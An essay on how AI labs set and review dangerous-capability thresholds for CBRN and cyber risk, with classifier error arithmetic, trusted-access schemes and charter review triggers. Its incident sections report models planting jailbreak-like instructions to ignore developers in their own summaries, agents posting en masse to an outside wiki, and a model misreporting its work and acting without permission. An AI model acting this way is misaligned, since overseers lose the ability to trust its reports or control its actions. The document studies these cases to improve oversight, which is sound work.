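Hong and colleagues reported an interval and left others to decide how much help is too much. Amazon's researchers and their partners chose the cut-off before they collected the data. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, break the question "does this model provide uplift?" into separate criteria for who takes part, which attacks the study covers and what size of effect counts. ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

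The study recruited 527 non-experts. In most domains, they needed at least one relevant college course but could not have a degree in the subject. Each wrote a plan for a fictional attack. One group used the model from the start, another never used it, and another planned without it on the first day and revised with it on the second. This design separates help with writing a plan from help with improving one. A pool of 67 experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had contributed to.

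An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and equal to at least 10% of the scale on at least one measure. It also had to appear both when people started with the model and when they used it to revise. Only the radiological domain met this standard. Amazon then added targeted training data and updated its content filter, and on a retest the model no longer exceeded the cut-offs. Because the retest included these protections, it measured residual risk and doesn't establish whether the model had lost the ability or had only become less likely to use it.

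Another criterion was whether the model gave instructions as good as those of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. The cut-off was 10% of plans, and the model passed it in every domain, from 19% in biology to 69% in chemistry, so the criterion can't help staff decide which domains are dangerous. The study's main limitation is that nobody carried out the plans, so the experts were grading how feasible they looked on paper. The laboratory trial suggests that beginners struggle most with the practical work.

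Amazon's rule also puts the burden of proof on showing danger. A study that is too small or too noisy will tend to result in a finding of "no material uplift", and the researchers' correction for testing many measures at once makes a finding of uplift even less likely. This is normal in science, where the aim is to avoid reporting effects that don't exist, but in a safety review, missing a real effect may be the worse mistake.

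### When a lab can't rule a capability out

The alternative is to treat a threshold as crossed unless the evidence rules it out. The two approaches give opposite answers for the laboratory trial if a charter sets its threshold at doubling a novice's chance of success. Under a rule like Amazon's, the mid-2025 models don't cross that threshold, because the measured improvement wasn't significant. The alternative rule treats them as crossing it, because the interval runs up to 2.62 and so doesn't rule out a doubling.

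Anthropic applied the cannot-rule-out rule to Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Its tests included trials of the model's help with planning, attempts by experts to elicit dangerous answers, long virology tasks and a check on whether the model could evade DNA screening. Anthropic still couldn't rule out that the model gave enough help to require stronger safeguards, so it released the model with them. OpenAI similarly tightened security around Astra before it had a final determination.

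The rule makes the lab bear the consequences of its own uncertainty, which gives it a reason to test well. But those consequences can be serious, because protections that turn out to be unnecessary still delay releases and block legitimate users. The classification also becomes less informative. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic finds it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use Claude Mythos 5 to develop chemical or biological weapons, yet it treats the model as having that capability. An outsider who reads only the classification can't tell whether a model clearly has the capability or Anthropic just couldn't rule it out. And once models get nearly everything right on a test, the test can no longer be used to rule out the capability in any of them.

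Nobody can rule anything out with complete certainty, so the rule also needs a stated level of confidence. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research lacks one. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6. This was a sensible way to do much of the work that crossing the threshold would require without settling whether the model had crossed it, although it also let Anthropic choose which duties to take on early.

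The subjective evidence included a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and recommended a bigger sample and more finely graded answers. METR also objected that the argument overlooked that AI might substantially speed up research before it could automate all of it.

By November, as thezvi recounts, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up progress inside Anthropic by a factor of 1.88 (95% interval 1.62 to 2.28), against Anthropic's threshold of 2. When METR refitted its statistical model 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or more. The estimate was for a more advanced internal model than Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic concluded in the Mythos 5.2 system card that this model did not double its rate of progress. A day after the release, Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met, based on expected progress.

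If the charter had used the most likely value, 1.88 would not have counted as crossing the threshold. A chance of about one in three would clearly have counted if the charter had required staff to treat the threshold as crossed unless the chance was below 10%. The 10% is only an example, but the charter would have to specify some figure for two reviewers to reach the same answer from the same estimate.

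### Anthropic's biology findings for Mythos and Opus

Anthropic treats its recent top models as having CB-1 capabilities (known weapons). Whether they have CB-2 capabilities (novel weapons) has been harder to determine, but each time Anthropic has decided that the model does not.

| Model | Finding on CB-2 | Anthropic's explanation or caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Not crossed | A "much less clear judgment than for previous models" |
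| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not crossed | Held "with some uncertainty" |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not crossed | Only modestly different from Mythos 5.1, with several of the same weaknesses |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Not crossed | Good at literature review and analysis, poor at judging what is new or important |

Anthropic doesn't seem to apply the cannot-rule-out rule here. It uses that rule for CB-1, where doubt is enough to treat the model as having the capability, but for CB-2 it weighs the evidence and accepts some doubt. The Mythos 5 finding is the most uncomfortable of the four. Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which comes close to the wording of the CB-2 threshold before the revision of May 2026. (The earlier wording also required a worse catastrophe than COVID-19, so the model might have fallen short anyway.)

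*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic introduced safeguards in response to both thresholds, although it had found that only one had been crossed. Anthropic then kept the same biological safeguards for Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, and extended them to Opus 5.5. A CB-2 finding would therefore have changed less for an ordinary user than the name suggests.

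The outside review of the Mythos 5.1 finding agrees that the model probably doesn't reach CB-2, but considers the evidence thin. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the main exercises, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic let outside organizations examine a similar version of the model for other risks, such as acting autonomously, but disclosed no outside check for chemical and biological risks. Because the finding depends so much on a few people's judgement, a second group's assessment would be more useful than another automated test.

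The evidence can be hard to interpret, as it was for Mythos 5.2. In the November exercise, 13 of 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in a scenario about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But feasibility scores were low, and Anthropic described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research of only shallow relevance and overestimating the novelty of small variations.

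Anthropic cleared Opus 5.5 partly because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, a model it had cleared with some uncertainty. While accepting the finding, thezvi doubts that this method would catch a sudden change in advance. It could also miss gradual change, because a series of modest differences can add up to a large one without any single comparison looking alarming. Anthropic already refers to weaknesses that it considers "disqualifying" for CB-2. If it listed them with a test for each, staff could see how many remained instead of judging how much the latest model differed from the previous one.

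### One answer for a vaccine and a weapon

Even when everyone agrees that the model has the capability, staff still have to decide which uses to allow. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A rule against helping with dangerous pathogens or toxins would have blocked both.

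Repair and attack overlap in the same way in cybersecurity. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi describes one practical line, which is to let the model analyze source code but not search for flaws in binaries, the finished programs that a computer runs. People who maintain software normally have its source code, while somebody attacking a commercial product often has only the binary. The line is rough, because attackers can also read open-source code, and a company may have good reasons to inspect a binary it has bought.

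DualChem, a benchmark from October 2026, tested how models handle this ambiguity in chemistry. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI, built it under an agreement with NIST. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 questions that chemists wrote so that the same request could serve either legitimate research or harm. More than 30 models averaged about 50% accuracy, and the best reached about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% alone and 48% with a model's help. This is a large gain for people who already have training, but it only brought them to about the average model's score.

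The models often identified a question as potentially dual-use but still gave a substantive answer, so recognizing the risk was only weakly connected to refusing. Some of those answers may have been appropriate, because all 600 questions were designed to have a legitimate use and refusing every one would also have been a failure. The models' severity ratings matched the experts' poorly, which is more worrying. A lab therefore can't assume that a model will sort these requests well on its own, even if the model can explain what "dual-use" means.

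Models have also refused too much in the past. *Forbidden Science* (2025), an earlier benchmark of how models respond to sensitive science questions, grew out of an Anthropic restriction on discussing chemical methods for recycling plastic.

### Who is asking, why, in what detail and at what scale

Beyond the subject of a request, the simplest thing an AI lab can consider is who the user is. A hospital laboratory, for example, has an address, a track record and something to lose. But credentials are better evidence of training than of intent. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who were using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Those scientists might well have passed a check of their qualifications.

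The stated purpose helps when somebody can verify it, for example by checking it against an approved research project. Otherwise it is easy to fake, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Even real evidence of good work can mislead. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacker who claimed to have earned bug-bounty payments, which companies offer for reporting flaws, from two of the companies the hacker had broken into and extorted.

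Sorting by detail means allowing a general explanation of how something works while restricting a complete procedure. This suits students, patients and journalists, who rarely need the procedure, but is hardest on professional researchers, who do. Someone can also get around it by asking for the pieces one at a time, so a filter that checks each message separately will miss some of the worst cases.

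Checking an app for passwords that a programmer accidentally left in the code is routine security work, but doing it at a large scale may not be. Anthropic found one operator who had downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them all. Each search would look innocent alone, so a lab has to connect requests over time to notice the pattern. That requires keeping records of what people ask, which reduces their privacy. thezvi notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that anyone who used Fable had to accept 30 days of data retention.

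### Why most flags are wrong

Labs apply rules like these automatically using *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers. Even an accurate classifier will mostly flag harmless people, because attackers are rare.

Suppose a lab receives 100,000 requests about biology, of which 10 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

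| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10 | 9 or 10 |
| Harmless | 99,990 | About 1,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | About 1,010 |

The classifier classifies about 99% of requests correctly, but fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. A person who spent ten minutes on each flag would need about four working weeks to review the batch and would find 9 or 10 malicious requests. Assuming one request per person, a lab that banned every flagged user would ban about 100 innocent people for each attacker.

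Blocking the requests is still worthwhile if the expected damage from answering one malicious request is more than about 105 times the harm from blocking one harmless request. For a model that could contribute to a pandemic, that condition is not hard to meet. The lab can also reduce the harm from blocking. When Fable's classifier flags a request, the system passes it to a less capable model, so the user gets a weaker answer instead of none.

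Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked in this way. thezvi estimated that the safeguards affected about 5% of ordinary requests across biology, cybersecurity and AI development. He defended the approach, arguing that the realistic alternative was to give users the weaker model all the time. Anthropic later rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. On 7 August 2026, it said the update had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. If the false flags in the example fell by that much and the classifier still caught 95% of malicious requests, 150 false flags would remain. That would be a big improvement for users, but only about 6% of flags would be correct.

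Looking at accounts instead of single requests should help. With these error rates, an ordinary user who sends 20 requests will usually have no flags, while somebody who sends 20 malicious ones will have about 19. But classifiers don't make mistakes at random. A virologist doing legitimate work will trigger the same classifier repeatedly, and that account will look much like the attacker's, so the lab needs to know who the person is.

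### Trusted access

*Trusted access* means giving vetted people or organizations a version of the model with fewer restrictions. The lab makes most of the decision when it vets the user, so it doesn't have to work out the intent behind every question. Fable and Mythos are the clearest example because they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organizations can apply for Mythos through one program for the life sciences and another for cybersecurity.

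Vetting also increases the share of the public classifier's flags that are correct. Suppose professional researchers account for 800 of the 1,000 harmless flags in the example, and the lab vets them all and moves them to a separate service. The public classifier now flags 200 harmless requests along with the 9 or 10 malicious ones, so between 4% and 5% of its flags are correct. But if a vetted researcher sent one of the malicious requests, weaker filters would now apply to it, and the lab would have to catch it through the initial check or by monitoring the account.

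The person using an account may not be its owner. In one case Anthropic describes, attackers stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Vetting therefore has to cover how well an organization protects its access, as well as how it plans to use it. Vetting also raises a fairness problem, because a large drug company can complete an application more easily than a small university laboratory in a poor country.

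Sometimes a lab can restrict what a model is used for instead of who can use it. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's business customers can use Mythos 5.2 without joining the cybersecurity program if they use it through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks the repairs. A product designed for one task allows fewer other uses than an open chat window.

Labs that offer trusted access still need a good public filter, because most people will never apply. In early tests of Fable 5.2, Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than with Fable 5.1, and said the safeguards were equally robust. Professional biology and drug development remained largely restricted, and vetting programs matter most for that work.

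### Writing the unclear zone into a charter

A charter should tell staff what to do when they can't decide whether the definition applies. Suppose a lab has set an indicative threshold of 70 on a virology test, and a new model averages 66 over repeated runs, with scores from 61 to 71. Four kinds of clause would handle this result differently.

| Clause | What happens to the model |
|---|---|
| Safety margin of 10 points | Staff act as if the threshold were 60, so they add safeguards |
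| Default to review | Some runs reach 70, so staff must ask for a review |
| Named decider | One person reads the evidence and rules by a set date |
| Record of past rulings | Staff look up the last model that scored in the 60s and the reasons for its ruling |

A safety margin can be applied quickly, without a meeting. Anthropic uses one in its biology classifier, which deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely benign but close to dangerous ones. The company started with a wide margin and narrowed it as the classifier improved, which let it release the model weeks or months sooner than if it had waited. A margin may become permanent if nobody is responsible for narrowing it, so the charter should set a date for reconsidering it.

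Margins are harder to set for capabilities, because testers have to know how far a model is from the threshold. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer large enough to cover a sixfold scale-up of a model. In 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one field hadn't been designed to establish this buffer, and that it had used rough predictions because its techniques couldn't predict one confidently. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes a more practical kind of margin. Labs would keep thresholds such as CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add warning levels between them, based on which bottlenecks to making a weapon the model has reduced. Staff could then add protections in stages without knowing exactly how close the model is to a threshold.

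A clause that defaults to review is better when a mistake would be serious and cases are few, as with a new frontier model. It removes the temptation to resolve doubt in favor of launching on schedule. It would be unworkable for individual user requests, as the thousand false flags in the example show. The clause also needs to define doubt with a test that is easy to apply, such as "any run reaches the threshold", because the result of a test like "staff have concerns" depends on which staff are consulted.

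Some cases can't wait for a committee, but a named person can decide them the same day. The charter should assign this to a role and name a deputy, and the person deciding shouldn't be responsible for shipping the model. One person will judge cases more consistently than whichever engineer is on duty, but may also repeat the same mistake. Requiring a few sentences of written reasons takes little time and makes it easier for others to challenge the decision.

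Staff can keep those reasons in a record of past rulings and use it much like case law. If they decided in March that a model fell below the threshold because it couldn't correct its own experimental mistakes, and a model in June can, they know that the March ruling doesn't apply to the new model. Without the reasons, they would know only that a similar score had been acceptable before. The record should also include the test conditions, the strongest evidence against the ruling and what would have changed the decision. Staff should compare each new model with the last one that was clearly below the threshold, even if that was several releases ago, so that a string of borderline rulings doesn't become the standard for the next one.

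## What starts a review and what a review decides

A clause that makes review the default has no effect until someone requests a review. Charters therefore need *triggers*, which are events or findings that oblige staff to make a *review request*, and a procedure for handling that request. Published charters and lab announcements contain five kinds of trigger: a test result, a change to a model or its use, a date, an incident, and a concern raised by an employee. A lab needs several kinds because each misses problems that another would catch.

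### Test results and changes

On the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI's staff concluded that they could no longer rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. In response, the company paused work that wasn't secure enough, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, and planned more testing with government agencies and outside safety organizations, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

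A test result can start a review only if somebody ran the test, so charters also name changes that oblige staff to test. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers a deployment, whether new or updated, if it could plausibly reach a capability threshold and no existing report on safeguards deals with the risks. It gives four examples of these covered deployments:

- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release
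- any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use
- any significant change in the conditions of use of an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, releasing its weights or adding major features, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply
- incremental updates, and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones), if their capabilities rise unexpectedly and significantly

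The entry on conditions of use matters because a model can become more dangerous without further training by the lab. Once its weights are public, anyone can train away its refusals. A model that could only describe an attack may be able to carry it out after somebody connects it to the right tools.

The entry on incremental updates is harder to apply. The framework requires the full set of automated tests for covered models, but staff can't tell that an update is covered until they know it brought an unexpected jump. A footnote adds that a model distilled, fine-tuned or compressed from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have grown significantly. This avoids a lot of pointless work, since most such models are weaker than the original or barely different from it. But it means that the first sign of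 a jump may come from whatever tests the product team happened to run. A short automated test of dangerous capabilities on every update would make finding a jump depend less on luck.

### Dates

Only a scheduled date can start a review when nobody has noticed anything. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Each report must cover every publicly deployed model, as well as internal models that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, either from misalignment in high-stakes settings or from automated research. These include, at a minimum, any internal model doing large-scale research with full autonomy.

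The policy also requires Anthropic to analyze individual models outside the six-month cycle in two situations. The first is when Anthropic publicly releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analyzed in public. The second is when it determines that an internally deployed model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any of those models. In the second situation, Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis.

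The 30 days run from the determination, not from the day staff began using the model, so a slow determination postpones the deadline. The internal trigger also leaves out chemical and biological weapons. That is reasonable as long as only trusted staff can reach the model, but it means the public gets no early warning of a jump in weapons capability before release.

A series of small releases could also avoid the public trigger. A system card counts as a public analysis, so if each model has one and is only slightly better than the last, no single release is "significantly more capable" than everything before it. The regular Risk Report would still cover the latest model within six months.

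### Incidents and employees' concerns

The Hugging Face break-in set off many reviews at once. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Staff then reviewed each job to decide whether it could safely resume. Some restarted under new controls, and others needed further changes.

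OpenAI handled the Hugging Face break-in and another incident differently because it classified them differently. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes agents that wrote roughly 18,000 posts to a dormant German-language wiki. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI had filed this under research rather than security, because it had historically treated misalignment as a research question to discuss in publications such as system cards. Reuters, cited by The Next Web, reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before it became public. The Hugging Face break-in went through the ordinary security response, and OpenAI disclosed it publicly the next day. In both cases the models had acted on somebody else's systems, so a trigger based only on whether outsiders were affected would have caught both, however OpenAI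 classified them.

OpenAI then set up a process for cases like these. Asianet Newsable, drawing on reporting by Axios, explains that any employee can now flag a suspected incident to the safety and alignment teams, who assign it to one of three tracks:

| Track | Time until public disclosure |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Longer, particularly if third parties are involved |

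OpenAI announced the process along with six new incidents. In one, an unreleased model from the Astra family had inserted instructions resembling a jailbreak, including directions to ignore messages from developers, into 27 of its own working summaries. The deadlines determine when the public hears about such a case, but not when OpenAI must decide whether staff may keep using the model in the meantime.

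OpenAI has a stricter rule for that decision when the alarm comes from its automated monitoring. When the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A lab could use the same default when an employee reports something equally serious, perhaps with a longer time limit.

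Employees can also complain that the lab is breaking its own rules. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) requires managers to escalate issues promptly and promises protection from retaliation. Since April 2024, OpenAI has had an anonymous hotline, and its staff have the right to go to government agencies. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports that it isn't following its policy. Staff can choose who receives their report, and the choices must include an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the person in charge of carrying out the policy. The board hears about the reports every quarter.

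These channels are for incidents, misconduct and breaches of policy. An engineer who thinks last week's update made a model surprisingly good at virology isn't reporting any of those. Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's policy explicitly gives staff the right to refer a capability for review, though the 2024 US biology policy gave such a right for research projects. A charter that adds this right should also require a written reply, so that the engineer knows somebody looked at the referral.

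### From the Capabilities Report to a recommendation

Under OpenAI's framework, staff run automated tests on a new frontier model before its release and put the results in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. The group's chair makes any final decision the group needs. The team that wants to launch therefore doesn't decide whether the framework applies, although the group can only settle doubts that somebody brings to it.

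After reading the Capabilities Report, the group has three possible responses:

- find that the model has crossed a threshold, and recommend the corresponding safeguards if they aren't already in place
- find that it hasn't, and recommend no further action
- ask for a deep dive because the evidence isn't sufficient

The framework describes the "no" finding only for models that scored below the indicative thresholds, and even then the group "may" clear the model but doesn't have to. It gives no separate instructions for a model that exceeded an indicative threshold but looks harmless to the reviewers. A deep dive seems the natural response.

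OpenAI needed that kind of further evidence for Astra. It found that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. A perfect score doesn't show how much more the model could do, and OpenAI was also concerned that material from the test had contaminated the results. So it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, all disclosed between June and August 2026. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

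Experts then tried the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the computer itself after a user opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an unprivileged account full control. These results matched the wording of the Critical threshold much more closely than any score on known vulnerabilities could, because the threshold requires previously unknown flaws in hardened systems.

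When a model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways deployment could lead to severe harm and the safeguards against each. It also includes evidence that the safeguards work, an estimate of the remaining risk, and any notable limitations in the information. The group considers the report alongside the model's capabilities, the threat model, and the risk other companies' models already pose. It can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release.

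The group's options don't include an outright refusal, but recommending a wait for safeguards that don't exist yet would have the same effect. The group also commits to keeping its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as it can. OpenAI's leadership receives all of them and may reject them.

OpenAI keeps a record of the reports, the group's decision and its reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, with some limits for highly sensitive information. The Frontier Governance Framework also requires OpenAI to document why it accepts a residual risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might stop holding. Those conditions can then serve as triggers for another review. For example, if the group approved a model because only vetted customers could use it, a plan to offer it to everyone should reopen the case.

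The procedure has a fast track for urgent risks but no deadlines for ordinary cases. Astra went from the first warning to a formal determination in 26 days. OpenAI announced that determination in the same post as its finding that the model's safeguards were sufficient for release, so outsiders can't tell how long the safeguards review took or whether the group sent anything back. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the launch two days later.

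### Whether the procedure survived the reorganization

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that both accounts agree on the new arrangement, in which separate senior staff are responsible for different subjects, such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

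The written procedure still stands: the Safety Advisory Group conducts reviews, leadership makes the final decision and a board committee provides oversight. None of these roles depended on the Preparedness team. OpenAI designated Astra under the same framework a month after the reported change. In November, OpenAI still described roles for the group and the board committee, but in looser terms. It said its determinations at each stage of development "may be reviewed" with the group, whereas under the framework the group receives a Capabilities Report on every covered model. The November description also covers research and staff use, so "may" could mean that minor internal steps don't need a committee. The promised rewrite of the framework should settle this.

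The reorganization matters more for the people who prepare the evidence. The Next Web makes a fair case that a central team can become a place where people file warnings without acting on them, while specialists who work beside the engineers may notice a problem sooner. The argument against the change is that no single team now sees everything, which could be a particular problem for cybersecurity. The Preparedness Framework warns that a model able to get around sandboxes and monitoring could undermine OpenAI's ability to track all other risks, so somebody has to read the cyber findings alongside those on biology and self-improvement. The head of safety could do this, but the framework should assign the task.

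The Next Web suggested judging the new arrangement by whether OpenAI would announce the next pause itself or leave others to discover it. Less than a month after Astra's launch, OpenAI announced one. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns that researchers raised during internal testing. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Neither problem is a dual-use capability with a High or Critical threshold, so a review that looked only at those thresholds could have approved the model.

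### Requests that leave the lab

A lab may also need to tell outsiders that a model has a dangerous new ability. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a US system for this. Developers and independent researchers would send evidence of a capability to a government coordinator, under a mix of mandatory and voluntary rules. The coordinator would pass noteworthy reports to working groups of "defender" agencies, which would analyze them and prepare a response.

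The proposal borrows from the way security researchers report software flaws, but a capability is harder to deal with than a flaw, which usually has an owner who can fix it. No single fix can protect everyone from a model that is good at finding flaws, and another lab may reach the same ability a few months later. A report would mainly give others time to prepare. For example, hospitals could update their software, or DNA companies could tighten their screening.

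*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* asks Congress to appoint the coordinator and fund government involvement in testing. Labs could follow several of its other recommendations without waiting for a law, by setting up a way for independent researchers to report capabilities, writing response plans, and building working relationships with defenders. It also recommends a common language for reports. Without one, an agency that received an "OpenAI High" and an "Anthropic CB-1" on the same day would have to compare two differently worded thresholds before it knew which to handle first.

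The US government has since put more effort into testing models itself. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that by May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, had agreements to examine models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before and after release. It had also renegotiated earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. *US to evaluate upcoming models* adds that the tests would focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The government did not disclose the agreements' details or what it would do about a bad result.

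The executive order of June 2026 added the voluntary review of up to 30 days before release. Forlini (2026) reported on 4 August, in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, that the White House had no plans to publish the framework for these reviews. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or reveal who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted Astra, and he called the process "productive".

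Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, but that doesn't justify hiding the criteria. A government can announce that it tests whether a model helps with making known pathogens, and what happens if it does, without publishing the questions.

Until it does, a charter can't base its rule for submitting a model on the government's criteria, so the lab needs its own trigger. Astra's dates suggest that a lab should submit a model when it first concludes that it can't rule out Critical capability, rather than wait for a formal determination. OpenAI released Astra 28 days after it reached that conclusion, but only two days after the formal determination. A lab that waited for the determination before it contacted the government would have left almost no time for a 30-day review.

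Outside assessors can also work without a separate request for each model. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that give METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire access to some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including unfinished versions of models, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI had promised independent assessments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Assessors with this access can look for failures the lab didn't think to ask about, which helps when the lab's triggers for review are too narrow.

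### A hypothetical request

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a lab sells a coding agent to businesses. The lab's charter copies OpenAI's procedure and cyber thresholds. Version 4.4 is a routine update meant to help the agent work with large programs. In an ordinary quality check, the agent looks for flaws that engineers planted in 50 programs. Version 4.3 found 12 of the flaws, and version 4.4 finds 31.

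An incremental update triggers a review if it brings an unexpectedly significant increase in capability. The engineer who ran the check holds the release and files a request the same day.

| Part of the request | Entry |
|---|---|
| What changed | More training on large programs; same tools, customers and safeguards |
| Why it needs a review | Planted flaws found rose from 12 to 31 out of 50; the team expected 15 at most |
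| Threshold in question | High, cybersecurity: automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities |
| Last ruling | Version 4.3 was below High because it rarely turned a flaw into a working exploit |
| Decision needed | Whether to release to all customers in two weeks |
| Main uncertainty | Whether version 4.4 is also better at writing exploits |

The engineer attaches the raw results, the settings, the number of attempts, and the computing power the agent had. The engineer also reruns version 4.3 under the same settings, in case the improvement came from a change in the test. Reviewers use a sample of transcripts to check whether the agent worked out where the flaws were or recognized programs from its training data.

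The Capabilities Report adds the lab's automated cyber tests, which staff ran on a variant of the model that almost never refuses. Version 4.4 wrote working exploits for 9 of 40 known flaws, up from 4 but below the indicative threshold of 16. That increase might be due to chance because the test is small, but the jump in finding flaws is far too large to be chance.

The reviewers could clear the update, because the threshold requires exploitation as well as discovery and the exploit score is well below 16. That follows the threshold's wording, but it doesn't account for customers who might take the flaws the agent finds and use another model to write the exploits. The reviewers could instead treat version 4.4 as High because they can't rule out that it meets the threshold. The lab would then need a Safeguards Report, which might cover blocks on exploit writing, checks on customers who scan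 other people's software, and a less restricted version for verified security teams.

They could also ask for a deep dive, which is the best response here because the evidence doesn't settle the question either way.

Two outside testers spend a week using the agent against up-to-date software in its default configuration. Meanwhile, customers keep using version 4.3, so the delay does the lab little harm.

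Suppose the testers find 20 new flaws with the agent's help, and the agent turns three of them into working exploits, each time with hints from a person. The reviewers rule that version 4.4 is below High and recommend release. The lab also has to report the 20 flaws to the software's maintainers. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* is a reasonable model for that step. Under that policy, staff confirm that each flaw affects security, a security engineer checks the report before it goes out, and the lab usually publishes only after the maintainer agrees.

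The record of the ruling could be as short as this:

> Version 4.4 is below High. It finds flaws much better than 4.3, but it needed hints from a person for each of its three working exploits in the deep dive. The strongest evidence against this ruling is that exploits on the automated test rose from 4 to 9 out of 40. One reviewer would have ruled High. This ruling lapses in six months, or earlier if the automated score reaches 13 or the agent gains tools for running code against live systems. Reviewers should compare later versions with 4.3 as well as 4.4.

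### Too many reviews or too few

The engineer in this example had to decide that a jump from 12 to 31 was worth reporting. A broader trigger, such as a review of every update, would make that decision unnecessary. But it would also take up more of the reviewers' time, and reviewers miss things when they are rushed.

Suppose two reviewers have a combined 40 working days a month. If they review all 40 of the lab's monthly updates, they have one day for each and recognize half of the dangerous ones. If a narrower trigger selects only 10 updates, they have four days for each and recognize 90% of the dangerous ones among those 10. Even if that trigger misses a fifth of the dangerous updates, the reviewers catch 72% of all dangerous updates (0.8 × 0.9), against 50% under the broad rule. With these invented figures, the narrower trigger is better as long as it selects more than about 56% of the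 dangerous updates.

Anthropic's first policy required comprehensive testing at least every three months. In 2024, the company extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over more thorough testing and better methods.

Broad triggers also affect the staff who file review requests. If the lab sends 480 updates a year for review and only one is dangerous, staff will probably start copying the last request and changing the version number. In its framework, OpenAI expects most deployments to reuse existing safeguards, which is efficient but makes copying easy. Requiring staff to describe what changed since the last approved version would make the form harder to fill in without thinking.

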